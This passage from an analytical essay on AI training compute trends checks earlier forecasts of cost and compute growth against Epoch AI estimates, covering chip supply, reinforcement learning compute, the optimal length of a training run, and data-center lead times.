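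His vaguer written claim was that compute could keep growing substantially for at least five years. It held up, since GPT-4 used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### Actual costs and Carey's limits

Carey's limits on spending were upper bounds, so they aren't contradicted by the fact that the trend ended early. He also judged chip prices well. According to Epoch AI, the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year since 2023, in the middle of his range.

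But companies were spending far less than Carey's limits at the time he thought they could reach them. At the 2018 growth rate, a company would have spent $20 billion on one experiment by January 2022 at the latest. More than a year after that, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, a fortieth of Carey's limit. Compute growth slowed while the largest training runs still cost far less than his limit, so the limit can't have caused the slowdown.

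Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2.4 times that Cottier and colleagues found but still far below what the 2018 trend required. The newer figure fits Epoch AI's other numbers, because with compute growing 5 times a year, it implies that a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computation each year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, costs grew 2.9 times a year, which is between the two estimates.

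Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also reported a claim by Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, that a single run would cost nearly that much in 2024. No public estimate of a run's cost has reached $1 billion yet. GPT-6 Astra's final run cost roughly $600 million if it used twice as much compute as Grok 4 and compute prices had fallen at the usual rate.

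*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025, more slowly than the 2.4 times a year for the cost of training runs. It attributes the difference partly to longer training runs, which occupy the same machine for more time, and partly to rising staff costs. Staff costs can't explain it, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy. The longer runs would account for the whole difference, since training time grew 1.4 times a year and 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7.

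In an earlier version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues estimated AlphaGo Zero's training cost at $600,000, a fifth of the $3 million that Carey used for Google's internal cost. They consider their estimates for models trained on Google's chips accurate only to within a factor of five. Growth from $600,000 in October 2017 to Grok 4's $490 million again comes to 2.4 times a year. If costs keep growing at that rate, a single final training run will cost $20 billion in late 2029. If they grow 3.5 times a year, a run will reach that cost in mid-2028.

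Spending on whole research programs has already reached Carey's limit for a single experiment. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The same split of its $50 billion compute bill for 2026 would put $25 billion into research, which is more than Carey's limit but covers many experiments.

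Pesenti predicted that an experiment would never cost nine figures. He was proved wrong in less than six years, but he was right that companies couldn't keep up with tenfold annual growth.

### Whether progress turned away from compute

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling had to end. Their projection of that trend puts the cost of a training run at about $9.6 billion in March 2023, whereas GPT-4 cost roughly $80 million at cloud prices. Their inference that progress would come to rely more on better algorithms than on scale was less accurate. When they wrote in January 2022, the largest training run had used about 10^24 FLOP, and the record has since grown nearly a thousandfold.

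That increase came from three sources. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips per training run has grown 1.7 times a year, the length of runs 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Together these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, compared with the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly. The figures differ because the missing data vary from model to model. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth and need no extra chips. On the 2018 trend, laboratories would have run out of chips, but they did not come close to doing so. Training Grok 4 took about 28,000 H100-years, less than 0.2% of what the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could do in a year.

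Epoch AI's study of training times uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, with an interval of 2 to 6. If training compute also grows 5 times a year, algorithms contribute about 40% of the combined gain and compute contributes the rest. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to larger scale.

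Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best evidence for Lohn and Musser's view. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The change in method coincided with faster progress, but reasoning models need a lot of computation to train and use, which gave laboratories another reason to buy chips.

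### Why training compute is harder to use now

The leading developers now publish much less about their training runs than they did when Amodei and Hernandez made their estimates. For some models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had too little information to estimate the compute directly, so it inferred the figure from benchmark scores. These inferred figures help to count large models, but they aren't evidence that more compute produces more ability, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship when making them.

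In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Producing the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them, as AlphaGo Zero's simulated games did. Analysts again have to decide whether to count this computation as training compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes chip time a worse guide to the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in ordinary training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses 1% to 10% for the second range. An analyst who knows how long a laboratory used its chips, but not how it divided that time between the two kinds of training, could easily misjudge the number of operations by a factor of three.

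The final training run is also a small part of the computing that laboratories do. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. They found 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, since chips stand idle more often during experiments. The spending totals include basic research and models that were never released, so they cover more than the development costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Still, a final run costing $500 million can come with billions of dollars of other work that training-compute figures exclude.

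Growth in a laboratory's largest training run can overstate or understate growth in its total computing. A laboratory could make its largest run ten times larger without buying more chips, by moving its research computing into that run. It could also double its total computing while its largest run stayed the same size, by doing more experiments or letting its models reason for longer when people use them.

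### Time and chips

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the present rate. A run that has to finish on a certain date gains from each extra month of computing, but starting a month earlier means starting with worse chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length T is proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips per dollar 1.35 times:

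1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. Laboratories could compensate by adding chips faster, including during a run.

Adding chips takes longer as the amounts increase. Epoch AI's essay on lead times, the delay between planning a project and deploying the result, gives these rough figures:

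| What a laboratory has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. Investors want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the whole sequence. By the essay's estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Training runs could avoid the delay for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of their chips. OpenAI's training share is 10%, so using all its chips would be a tenfold increase, enough for about 1.4 years of fivefold annual growth.

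The slowdown in building isn't obvious yet. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

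Part of this growth comes from leading companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the capacity in operation. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than it does, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five.

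Like language models' catch-up growth before GPT-3, this can't go on indefinitely. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that keeping compute growth at 4 times a year would then require that spending to more than double every year.
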